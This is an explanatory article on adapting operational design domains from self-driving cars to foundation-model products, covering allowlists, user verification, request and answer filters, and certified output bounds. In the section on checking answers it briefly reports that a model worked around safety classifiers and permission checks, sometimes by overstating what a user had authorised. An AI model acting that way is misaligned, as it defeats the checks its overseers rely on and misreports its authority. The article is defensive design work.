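# Igor Krawczuk's proposal to set operational design domains for products built on foundation models

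## Igor Krawczuk, the 2024 project and the idea taken from self-driving cars

Igor Krawczuk is a machine-learning researcher who trained at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. In autumn 2023, Krawczuk proposed a project called "Towards realistic ODDs for foundation model based AI offerings" to AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams spend about three months on a research question. ODD stands for operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the stated conditions in which an automated system should work, such as road type, weather and speed. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many purposes. The project was to find out whether a company could state such conditions for a product built on a foundation model and keep the product within them.

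Krawczuk's title uses "offerings" rather than "models", and the distinction matters. A single foundation model may sit behind a homework tutor, a coding assistant and a bank's help desk. In each case, the user deals with a foundation-model product, which combines the model with the company's prompts, filters, tools and access rules. It is hard to say what conditions the model alone is meant for, because its appeal is that nobody has fixed its use, but someone can at least try to specify them for the bank's help desk.

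The camp's records for early 2024 list a team of five, including Krawczuk. The team made little of its work public, so the idea is easiest to understand through self-driving cars, where engineers have worked with it for longer.

### Operational design domains in driving

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, which sets out the Society of Automotive Engineers' vocabulary for automated driving. According to the definition reproduced in Claytex's *Understanding Operational Design Domain to create Informed Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, an ODD is the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road layout to be present or absent. Because the definition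 applies to individual features, one car can have several ODDs, such as one for motorway driving and another for parking itself.

An imaginary car has a driving feature designed for motorways with a central barrier, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice means traffic jams. These conditions make up its operational design domain (ODD), and all of them must hold at once. If it starts to rain, the car has left its ODD, even though the road and speed still meet the conditions. This is a domain exit, and the car needs a fallback, which is what it does whenever one happens. Here it asks the driver to take the wheel. If the driver does not respond within a few seconds, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

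According to Cho (2020), in the MIT thesis *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, SAE proposed the concept because technical limitations restrict what driving automation can do. Cho also pointed out that, several years into the work, engineers still had no clear standard or systematic process for evaluating a given system and determining its ODD.

The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, which writes technical standards for the car industry, puts the ODD at the start of safety work, on the grounds that developers cannot establish what a driving system can do until they have defined where it is supposed to operate. Drivers also need to know the ODD, because a person who does not know a system's limits will misuse it. An ODD is therefore partly a test plan and partly a message to the customer, and a document that serves one purpose well could serve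 the other badly.

An ODD can also control when a machine-learning component runs. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak of the German Aerospace Center's Institute of Flight Systems, describes a system that monitors whether the conditions of its ODD hold and turns the component on or off accordingly. The paper compares this with sensors and controllers, which have their own operating envelopes. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* reports that rail transport, logistics and mobile robotics also use ODDs, so the idea had spread beyond road vehicles before anyone tried applying it to chatbots.

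A system can still meet conditions outside its ODD. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a method that researchers at Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve built to check the data on which developers train and test driving systems. If developers intend a car for London, where it occasionally snows, but did not design it for snow, the method checks whether the data include snowy scenes anyway, because the car will meet snow and has to handle it safely. A second check compares how often a condition appears in the data with how often it occurs where the car will be used, so the data for a car meant for a rainy region should include a realistic amount of rain. A developer that falls short on either check can still submit evidence that the system is safe.

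A language product can end up outside its domain, as a self-driving car can when it snows in London. If a company designs an assistant for questions about tax returns, a user will eventually ask it about chest pain. The company cannot prevent this, so it can only decide beforehand how the assistant will respond. Detecting that it has left its domain is arguably easier for a car, which can measure its speed and detect rain with a sensor. The assistant has to rely on what users write, and they do not always describe their situation fully or honestly.

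### Krawczuk's research and views

Before taking up this problem, Krawczuk worked in other areas of machine learning. A 2023 podcast introduction describes Krawczuk as a doctoral student at LIONS, an EPFL laboratory, working on generative models and reinforcement learning for combinatorial problems, applied to integrated circuit design. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, and a combinatorial problem requires choosing among a huge number of discrete arrangements.) EPFL lists seven groups of co-authors for Krawczuk, five of which include Volkan Cevher, who is also at LIONS.

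One of those papers is *DiGress* (Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2022), to which Krawczuk and Clément Vignac contributed equally. *DiGress* presents a model that generates graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The model is a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by learning to reverse random changes. Training starts with a real graph and randomly edits it step by step, for example by adding or deleting an edge or changing a node's type, until little of the original structure is left. A neural network learns to predict each node and edge of the original graph from the edited one. To produce a new graph, the program starts from a random graph and runs the steps backwards, guided by the network's predictions.

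Earlier diffusion models for graphs had added continuous noise, of the kind that makes an image grainy. On a graph this puts a bit of an edge between every pair of nodes, and it then makes no sense to ask whether the graph is connected or how many cycles it has. Discrete edits avoid that. Vignac and colleagues also chose the edits with some care. For nodes, the table of probabilities at step *t* is

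*Q*ᵗ = αᵗ*I* + βᵗ**1***m*′

where *I* leaves the node as it is, *m* holds the frequency of each node type in the training data, and αᵗ and βᵗ add up to one. In words, a node keeps its type with probability αᵗ, and otherwise draws a new type according to how common the types are in real graphs. Edges follow the same rule. Since most pairs of atoms in a molecule have no bond between them, even a thoroughly scrambled graph stays sparse, which leaves the network less to repair. The model produced up to three times as many valid graphs as earlier methods on a set of planar graphs, the kind that can lie flat without any lines crossing. It was also the first to scale to a collection of 1.3 million drug-like molecules without a representation made specially for molecules.

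This is solid work on generative models, but it has no bearing on whether ODDs suit chatbots. A policy article in *Science* from December 2021, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), is more relevant. Its twelve authors, including Krawczuk, complained that the many AI ethics principles organisations had published often leave a gap between the "what" and the "how". A company promises safety, for example, but outsiders have no way to check. The article, which condenses and updates a report by 59 authors, proposes ways of checking. Developers would keep records for auditors and allow independent audits. Specialists would attack systems to find weaknesses, outsiders would earn rewards for reporting bias and safety flaws, and companies would share information about incidents, anonymously if necessary.

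The article does not mention ODDs, but one of its premises leads towards them. Avin and colleagues note that technical standards for showing that an AI system meets the ethical principles are often lacking, so experts have to evaluate particular systems in the settings where people develop and use them. To do that, an auditor must first know what the setting is supposed to be. The auditor could find this in a published ODD, which would also be a specific promise that the company could be held to.

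Krawczuk's broader opinions about AI are on record mainly in a joint interview with the researcher Carla Cremer, released in February 2023 as episode *#99* of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the episode notes, both guests hold that AI risk is an old problem of politics, power and control, that solutions to it are known, and that empirical work should drive threat models (accounts of who or what could cause harm and how).

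The host, Tim Scarfe, had also seen a nearly finished paper by Krawczuk, "Why I Do Not Worry About AGI Risk", and summarised it on air. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) By Scarfe's account, Krawczuk thinks that alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people want, is either no problem at all or the same as some familiar political problems: how to get an agent to act in the interest of the person it acts for, how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and how to govern companies well. Scarfe said Krawczuk also doubted that losing control of an AGI was a plausible danger, or one large enough to threaten humanity's existence. Scarfe was paraphrasing a draft, and Krawczuk may have included more qualifications.

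A partial machine transcript of the Machine Learning Street Talk episode contains remarks that are probably Krawczuk's own. It doesn't name the speakers, but one of them mentions "my lab" and its work on robust AI and fairness, which fits LIONS. In the closing minutes, this speaker says people have badly overblown the technical side of alignment. The most competent researchers the speaker knows see technical problems there, and expect to solve them through small improvements with tools they already have. The speaker is criticising the circle around LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument about AI catastrophe took shape. The speaker is glad these people exist and take the matter more seriously, but thinks they have accepted the hype that AI is wholly new. According to Scarfe's summary, Krawczuk is similarly unhappy with how people discuss AGI in effective altruism, a movement that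 tries to work out how to do the most good and that overlaps with LessWrong. Earlier in the transcript, the same speaker takes the European Union's data protection law as a sign of how such things usually go, with lawsuits, regulation and political debate, and calls the process "very boring".

Jacob Haimes published a second, much longer interview with Krawczuk, lasting almost three hours, in *Into AI Safety* on 3 June 2024. The show notes for the episode, *Scaling Democracy w/ (Dr.) Igor Krawczuk*, list chapters on alignment, threat models and the open release of models, where a developer lets anyone download the model itself, but they don't give Krawczuk's answers. The reading list doesn't show Krawczuk's position either. On biological risk, it includes both a paper on whether released models would give many people access to pandemic agents and an essay called "Exaggerating the risks".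 The notes call Krawczuk "almost Dr." and describe the thesis as not yet published.

### The AI Safety Camp project

AI Safety Camp chooses projects before teams. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, said the ninth camp followed the same calendar as the tenth, a year earlier. Project leads apply in September, and the organisers help them improve their proposals in October. Prospective team members apply in November, the leads interview them in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April. The ninth camp had 159 participants, the most so far, and two staff, the fewest so far. Every proposal got individual feedback, but two staff can't have given each one a full technical review.

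Krawczuk's proposal was the first of 29 on the list for that camp, under the heading "To not build uncontrollable AI". The heading is slightly odd for someone who, less than a year before, had doubted that losing control of AI was a serious danger. The two positions need not conflict, since a person can find a runaway superintelligence implausible and still want the seller of a medical chatbot to state what the chatbot is for. An ODD also suits Krawczuk's outlook rather well, as an existing tool for what Krawczuk considers an old problem, but that link is an inference and appears in neither the interview notes nor the project summary.

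Nicky Pochinkov, who led a different project at the same camp, wrote the summary as part of a guide to all the proposals. Pochinkov calls the summaries lossy and warns that most project leads had not reviewed them. The entry for Krawczuk's project also has slips. It abbreviates "operational design domain" to "OOD", which in machine learning normally means "out of distribution", a term for inputs unlike the training data. It also describes an approach "now allowing deviations" from the design, where "now" should clearly be "not". The overall direction is probably right, but the exact wording is poor evidence of what Krawczuk thinks. So is the summary's central contrast between today's blocklists of bad behaviour and an allowlist of permitted uses.

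According to Pochinkov, the project aimed to build a proof of concept and show that the approach is "hopefully feasible, economical and effective". A working demonstration could show that it is feasible, at least for one product. Showing that it is economical would require figures for the cost of writing and maintaining the limits, and for the business a company loses by turning requests away. Showing that it is effective would require comparing the harm caused by a product with an ODD and by a similar one without.

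The advertisement asked for four to six people and described five jobs. A "mining researcher" would look for use cases and draft the "slicing" of the ODD into bounded groups of uses. A "spec researcher" with experience in safety settings would draft guidelines and publish them as a request for comments. Someone else would study user access levels and know-your-customer checks, which establish who a user is before granting access. One or more people would read recent work on high-assurance methods for machine learning, which give strong grounds for trusting a system. The last recruit would build the proof of concept and needed to know OpenAI's services and how to design the interfaces through which programs call a model. That requirement suggests the plan was to build software around someone else's model without retraining it.

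Before Krawczuk's project, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) had proposed extending ODDs from vehicles to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a March 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. The camp project added a plan to build an ODD for a foundation-model product and test whether it worked.

The camp's records list four people beside Krawczuk (Paulius Skaisgiris, Scott Bursese, Arghya Sarkar and Tanvir Iqbal) but don't show who did which job. The only output listed is a GitHub organisation called genalgodds, classed as software, with no title or comment. A GitHub organisation is a shared account that can hold any number of code projects or none, so the entry alone is no evidence that the team finished a working demonstration. The records include no published specification, request for comments or literature review from the team. This is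 limited evidence that the team published none, because the camp asks people to add their papers and posts to the list themselves, and a team that ran out of time in April may never have gone back to it. Other teams from the same camp did enter papers and blog posts. Linsefors also mentions recordings of presentations from the end of the camp.

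## Stating what a product may be used for

The project summary criticises current methods of aligning language models for resembling a blocklist, which forbids listed behaviour and permits everything else. An operational design domain would work more like an allowlist, permitting only the listed uses.

The summary doesn't explain why an allowlist should be better than a blocklist, but the reason is easy to infer. People can ask a foundation model for nearly anything, in any wording, so nobody can list every bad thing it might do. An omission from a blocklist lets a harmful request through, while an omission from an allowlist means a customer with a reasonable question gets a refusal. The refusal is usually less harmful, and the company may well find out about it because the customer complains.

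Calling alignment training a "blocklist" is slightly unfair, because developers also reward good answers, and a model trained to refuse one recipe for poison will usually refuse others that its developers never thought of. An allowlist has a gap too, since a product can give terrible advice on permitted subjects. Khlaaf, who had already proposed ODDs for AI systems in general, similarly insists that in safety engineering, a system can hurt people while doing exactly what its designers intended, so engineers have to look for harm in the intended behavior as well as in failures.

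Khlaaf's own case for ODDs is about testing, and it is the stronger one. A general model has too many applications for anyone to assess the risks of them all. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and they have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. The argument holds even if blocklists work fairly well, because testers still need to know what the product is for.

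It's hard to tell how much of this Krawczuk would endorse. Krawczuk hosts the podcast muckrAIkers with Jacob Haimes, and begins the episode *AI Safety for Who?* by promising to discuss why AI safety is making the listener "actively less safe". That suggests a low opinion of the field, but it isn't an argument for allowlists.

For the approach to be feasible, as the project hoped, a company must be able to describe the permitted uses precisely enough that two employees sorting the same hundred customer messages would mostly agree on which ones are permitted. Whether it is also economical depends on how varied the demand is. If a few uses account for most of what customers want, a short specification is enough, but if many requests are one-offs, the company will constantly have to refuse them or redraft the specification. The approach can be effective only if much of the harm comes from uses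 outside the list and the people refused don't do the same thing with a less restricted product. A fraudster probably would switch products, while someone who asks a billing assistant about medication might call a pharmacist instead.

### Why the limits belong to the product

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that before foundation models, developers trained a model for one problem, such as whether to approve a loan, so governing the model amounted to governing its use. A foundation model can be used for many problems. If it occasionally produces a false summary, that is a small worry for someone summarising film reviews but a serious one for someone summarising legal contracts, and a limit on the model itself would have to suit both people.

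A product also includes things that the model doesn't, such as customer records and the staff who answer the phone. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues give separate domains to an aircraft, to the component that uses machine learning and to the model inside that component. In their example, the component has to handle take-offs at up to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above, and the rest of the component has to handle anything lower. Similarly, if a help desk must serve Welsh speakers but nobody has tested its model in Welsh, the product can send those messages to Welsh-speaking staff.

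Another AI Safety Camp team tried to put limits in the model itself. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety* describes a search for ways to make it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model towards chosen behaviours. Such a limit might survive if someone downloaded and retrained the model, whereas a help desk's rules can't. It makes most sense for behaviour that no product should have. It is less useful for stopping a bank's help desk from helping with homework, because a tutor built on the same model needs that ability.

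### Khlaaf's framework

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories. The application domain is the field of use, such as law or human health. The users and agents category includes the people whose data developers train on and nine possible roles for a human in the loop, one of which is "warm body". The "vector" is the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface. The other two categories are protected characteristics, such as race and disability, and assets, such as money and computing power.

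An assessor first chooses an application domain and a level of the system to examine, such as its design or maintenance. The assessor then goes through every category, including those that look irrelevant, and asks what could go wrong when they interact. Each hazard gets a row in a table, with a column for each category and a grade that combines severity (four levels) with frequency (five levels). The team proposes mitigations, grades the hazard again and repeats this until no undesirable risk remains.

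One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin cancer classifier. The hazard is that the training data don't properly represent parts of the population, and the trigger is someone using the classifier on non-white skin. The row lists human health as the domain, the end user as the person involved, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. The likely effect is more missed cancers. The hazard is graded 2B, meaning critical and probable.

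The word "probable" is the weak part. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood out of the paper, arguing that engineers can't work out failure rates from a model's design, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. An ODD also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models in safety-critical and defence systems should meet the risk thresholds those fields already have, which would at least give an assessor a standard to check against.

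Khlaaf uses the term "ODD" more loosely than carmakers do, since it covers race, which isn't an operating condition in the way that rain is. No hospital should want an ODD that restricts a cancer test to white patients, even if the developers tested it only on them, but listing race is useful because it exposes such gaps in testing. Khlaaf's framework as a whole is a way to find hazards within a chosen domain. The aim of the camp project went further, to a list of uses to which a company could hold its product. The project summary doesn't mention Khlaaf, and the two may have reached the idea separately.

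### Cutting the uses into slices

The team planned to divide an ODD into slices, or bounded groups of uses, but the project summary doesn't define them. A workable method would start with real requests from call transcripts and chat logs, and group those that can share a set of rules. Each slice then needs a statement of who may use it, what the product takes as input and what it may do. It also needs a set of tests and a list of excluded cases, particularly those that look like permitted ones. Engineers working on automated driving similarly divide an ODD into "µODDs". Kaakai and colleagues explain that these put bounds on safety-relevant measurements and can each have their own validation tests.

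Sorting requests by topic alone would produce bad slices, because a request to explain an electricity bill can need very different rules from a request to pay it. Piorkowski and colleagues propose that a company record the context of each use, including who interacts with the model, who uses the output and where the output ends up.

An imaginary electricity supplier wants an assistant that explains bills to anyone, changes payment dates for verified customers and passes large refunds to staff. A first draft of its ODD might look like this:

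| | Explaining bills | Changing payment dates | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone | Customers who have logged in and passed an identity check | Customers who have logged in and passed an identity check |
| Inputs | A bill that the user pastes in; the supplier's published tariffs | The customer's account; the date requested | The customer's account; meter readings; the reason for the claim |
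| Permitted actions | Explain charges and terms, without opening any account | Move the next payment by up to 14 days, once per billing period | Credit up to £50 if the billing system confirms an error; pass larger claims to staff |
| Excluded cases | Working out from a bill when a home is empty | Payments already sent to the bank; customers on a debt repayment plan | Disputed meter readings; compensation for power cuts |
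| Tests | Bills with estimated readings or two tariffs | Requests for 14 and 15 days; a second request in the same period | Claims for £50 and £50.01; claims with no matching error |

Under these rules, anyone can paste in a bill and ask what a standing charge is, but an unverified user who asks to move a payment has to log in first. When a verified customer claims £400, the assistant passes the claim to staff. Passing it on is a permitted action, so the assistant stays within its operational design domain (ODD). If the customer then asks for help with a gas boiler, the request is outside the ODD and the assistant needs a fallback.

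The categories that Kaakai and colleagues devised for aircraft data also help with writing tests. A nominal case is well inside the limits, like a £20 refund. An edge case puts one condition at its limit, like a refund of exactly £50, and a corner case puts more than one condition at its limit at once. An outlier falls outside the limits. Novelty, the awkward category, covers inputs that satisfy every stated condition but should be outside the limits, because the designers left a condition out. For example, a dead customer's son might log in with the customer's details, pass the identity check and ask to move the next payment. Every condition in the table would appear to hold, but the supplier should be dealing with the executor of the estate.

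Designers can also draw the limits too tightly. In the aircraft example, heavy cargo planes often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the design was never meant for them or somebody forgot a requirement. The supplier should expect to find both kinds of mistake after launch and revise the table to correct them.

### Deriving the limits from data

A supplier with a million old conversations might prefer to compute its limits from them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a way to do this for systems whose conditions engineers can measure. Each record becomes a point in a space with one axis per measurement, such as altitude or speed. Around each point *x*ᵢ, the method places a bell-shaped function:

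αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*x* − *x*ᵢ))

This equals one at the recorded point and falls towards zero further away, and the matrix Σᵢ sets how fast it falls along each axis. Points with close neighbours get wide bells and isolated points get narrow ones, so a single odd record doesn't bring a large area into the ODD. The method then combines all the bells into one score:

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

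A new set of conditions *x* scores close to one if it is very near a recorded point, or fairly near several. It counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some of the records and choose what share of legitimate conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also have examples that definitely belong outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bells that contribute most to those examples' scores until all of the scores fall below a chosen maximum.

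Christensen and colleagues first tested this method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew. They compared it with a convex hull, which is roughly the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. On a banana-shaped domain, they scored each estimate by dividing the area it shared with the true domain by the total area the two covered. The new method scored 0.775, while the hull scored 0.338 because it also enclosed the space inside the banana's curve.

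They then used records from two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, with 622,110 points for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones, and tested each result on a million new points. More than 99 per cent of the points that the method accepted belonged to the ODD. But although the method was set to wrongly exclude at most 10 per cent of points, it accepted only 59 per cent of those that belonged to the vertical domain and 46 per cent of those that belonged to the horizontal one. The 10 per cent limit applies when conditions occur as often as they did in the records, and many of the test points came from parts of the domain that the records hardly covered.

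For text, an engineer could run each message through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings end up close together. This would probably make a poor ODD. Embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, while the artificial tests went up to twelve, and the method already did badly on a sparsely sampled domain with five, where its standard widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an overlap score of at most 0.029. Messages with similar meanings may also need different permissions. "Move my payment date" and "move my mother's payment date" would be close together, but the supplier should treat them differently. Christensen and colleagues also deliberately left out neural-network detectors because a learned detector would itself need another ODD, and an embedding model would have the same problem because it is learned too.

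Even with perfect embeddings, the supplier would still have to decide what to allow. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If call-centre staff have spent years giving account details to plausible-sounding relatives, an ODD computed from their conversations will include that practice. The method might still help group old requests into candidate slices or flag unfamiliar messages, as long as people decide what each slice permits.

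### Objections

Unlike speed and rainfall, language has no units, so no instrument can measure how far a message is from being a question about a bill. Driving is also hard to specify, because conditions affect one another in ways that engineers can't fully write down beforehand. The best reply to the measurement problem is that many of the supplier's limits aren't about language. Ordinary software can verify whether a customer has passed an identity check, how many days a payment moves and how much money leaves the account, however the customer phrases the request. This works well for payment dates and refunds. It helps much less with explaining bills, where the product only produces text and a person or filter has to judge what the text is about.

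Steps that are each permitted can also add up to something harmful. Under the draft above, a customer who finds a £200 billing error can claim it as four refunds of £50, and no member of staff will see it. The supplier can fix this by limiting the total, for example to £50 in any twelve months. A short allowlist makes such problems easier to find. Four permitted actions give only 64 sequences of three, which a tester could check in full, whereas 200 actions give eight million. The combined effect of several answers in a conversation is harder to assess. Someone with a neighbour's bill showing half-hourly readings could ask about one evening at a time and learn when the house is empty, though each answer looks like an ordinary explanation. The supplier also cannot see what a user does with the answers in another company's product.

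The electricity supplier's customers want their bills sorted out, and they don't choose a supplier for what else its assistant can do. So the commercial objection to narrow limits, that they throw away the generality customers pay for in foundation models, isn't very convincing here. The supplier still benefits from a general model, because it can add a slice for moving house without training a new model and can reuse some of its earlier work. Piorkowski and colleagues make a similar point about risk assessment: when a company puts the same model to a new use, it has to examine the new use and context, but it already knows the model's own risks.

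The objection is much stronger for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, whose users expect help with tasks as different as filling in a tax form and fixing a dishwasher. Its maker could write an ODD broad enough to cover them all, such as "any lawful request from an adult", but would then have to specify what is unlawful, which is a blocklist again. The maker could instead allow riskier uses only for users whose identity or profession it has checked, and the camp project planned to study such access levels. That might work for advanced chemistry or medical dosing. For the everyday requests that make up most of such a product's use, an allowlist would either be too long to test or exclude much of what users want.

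## Keeping a product within its stated limits

The electricity supplier has to enforce its assistant's operational design domain (ODD), because writing down the limits doesn't stop the assistant from exceeding them. The supplier can check who the user is, what they ask for, and what the assistant is about to say or do. The supplier also needs a fallback for requests that fail a check, and a record of those failures so that it can correct the limits. The public description of Krawczuk's project mentions only the user check, so methods for the rest have to come from other researchers and from companies.

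### Checking the user

Pochinkov's *AISC 2024 - Project Summaries* has only one line on the planned study of access levels and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a request for drafts on their "feasibility". The word suggests that Krawczuk wasn't sure they were feasible, though it may not be Krawczuk's own. The summary doesn't specify the access levels.

The best reason to check users is that the wording of a request often isn't enough to decide whether to answer it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Either a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to alter a virus might ask it. A system that infers the purpose from the conversation relies on what the user chose to type. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation, such as an ID check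 or a professional certificate, because it is harder to fake.

Under this proposal, the provider and experts in the field sort sensitive outputs into categories and decide which credential each one requires. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns each answer to a category as the model produces it, and the system checks whether the user holds the required credential. This is still a blocklist, since anything outside the listed categories stays open. An ODD can add the same credential checks to an allowlist, as the supplier does when it requires customers to log in before changing a payment date.

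Wybitul argues that verification cannot make legitimate users worse off where a provider already refuses their requests, because it gives them a way to get access. Where the provider currently answers, verification adds friction. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, and that basic ID checks cost under $2 per user. But those queries are unevenly spread, so most people would never encounter the rule, while a microbiology student would encounter it constantly until verified.

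Wybitul calls the paper "only a high-level proposal" and reports no trial, although the title sounds more confident. He acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from what harmless users need, that some certificates are hard to get or don't exist in every country, and that classifiers will flag innocent answers. Linking requests to real names also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and a certificate of training doesn't show what its holder intends to do.

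Anthropic already runs something similar. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are slightly broader, because individual security researchers can also apply for Mythos, though only at the lowest of three levels:

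| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Review | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently longer | No set target; involves the US government |

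As in Wybitul's proposal, the permission covers only one subject. Someone Anthropic approves for cybersecurity still faces the biology safeguards, and some activities, such as extortion, are prohibited at every level.

The programme also has a rule close to an ODD. Approval covers an organisation's own security work, and each product or service it offers customers needs separate approval. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

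User checks fail in two ways. Approved people may still get refusals, as Anthropic warns, and they will complain. It is harder to notice when someone borrows or steals an approved account, because the only sign may be work that doesn't match the application for access. The model can't reliably judge who is entitled to what. Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1 found that it accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than another model, Opus 5. The supplier should therefore keep its record of permissions in a database that the conversation can't change.

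### Checking the request

The simplest way to check requests is to use a form that offers only permitted options. For example, customers might pick a new payment date from a calendar that shows only the next 14 days. Free text needs a filter. This could be a classifier trained on permitted and excluded requests, or a detector that flags messages unlike those the supplier has seen before. Either will sometimes accept a request outside the domain or refuse a valid one.

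The balance between these errors depends heavily on how many outside requests arrive. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the assistant gets 100,000 requests a day and 2 per cent fall outside its domain. A filter that stops 95 per cent of those 2,000 requests lets 100 through. If it also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the 98,000 valid requests, it turns away 980 customers' questions, about a third of its 2,880 refusals. With the same filter and different shares of outside requests, the results are:

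| Share of requests outside the domain | Outside requests let through | Valid requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 999 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 995 | 68% |
| 2% | 100 | 980 | 34% |
| 10% | 500 | 900 | 9% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 800 | 4% |

Half of the filter's refusals are mistakes when about 1 per cent of requests fall outside the domain, and most are mistakes when the share is lower. Until a supplier measures this share in its own traffic, it can therefore learn little from a filter's advertised accuracy about how customers will experience the filter. The share can also change overnight, for example if a popular post recommends the assistant for free homework help.

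The 1 per cent error rate is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Wybitul cites a rate of around 0.5 per cent for Constitutional Classifiers, a safety filter, and at that rate the product would still wrongly refuse 490 requests a day in the 2 per cent case. But the assumption that the filter stops 95 per cent of outside requests may be generous. People who wander off topic by accident usually accept a refusal, while people who want to misuse the product try again, so a test on ordinary stray questions will overstate how well the filter stops deliberate misuse.

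### Checking the answer or action

A filter on answers can catch some of what the request filter missed, because a harmless-looking question can still produce an answer outside the domain. If this second filter had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, it would cut the 100 missed requests to five. It would also refuse another 970 valid requests, and nearly half of all refusals would then be mistakes. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since a request unusual enough to get past one filter may well get past the other.

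Actions are easier to check than text, as the payment rules showed, provided the model can't get around the check. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The billing system, not the assistant, should therefore enforce the £50 limit on refunds.

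For text, most filters offer only a record of how they did in past tests. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, set out to give a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. They begin with the set of all possible texts and mark off a target domain, such as answers to health questions. Among the texts outside it, they call the risky ones *F*, for "forbidden", which leaves out harmless gibberish. A model *L* is certified at level ε if

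*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* and every answer *y* in *F*

This means that no prompt can raise the probability of any particular forbidden answer above ε. Nobody can list everything in *F*, so Emde and colleagues certify a model against a finite set of sample answers from outside the domain.

Their method, VALID, adds a second, much smaller language model called the guide, *G*, which they train only on text from the domain. The main model drafts an answer, and the program compares the probability that each model gives to it. It releases the draft only if

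log₂ [*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*

where *N* is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and *k* sets the strictness. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to *T* times, after which the system abstains. The guide sees the answer but not the prompt, so clever wording in the prompt can't directly change its score.

The guarantee follows in two steps. The program releases an answer only when the main model's probability for it is at most 2ᵏᴺ times the guide's, so the chance of releasing that answer on any one try can't exceed 2ᵏᴺ*G*(*y*). With up to *T* tries, the chance is at most *T* times as large. For the combined system *M*, this gives

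*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · *T* · *G*(*y*)

The prompt *x* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, which is why the bound holds whatever the user types.

In a toy example in the paper, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in an answer within the domain and 0.01 in one outside it, so the main model's probability per token is 2 times the guide's for the first answer and 10 times for the second. Setting *k* to 2 allows a factor of up to 4 per token, so it allows only the first answer. For answers of 20 tokens and a single try, the bound on the answer outside the domain is about 10⁻²⁸, far below the 10⁻²⁰ that the main model gave it. The bound on the answer within the domain is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is above the main model's 10⁻²⁰ and so doesn't restrict it. Even good answers have tiny probabilities here because each figure is for one exact wording.

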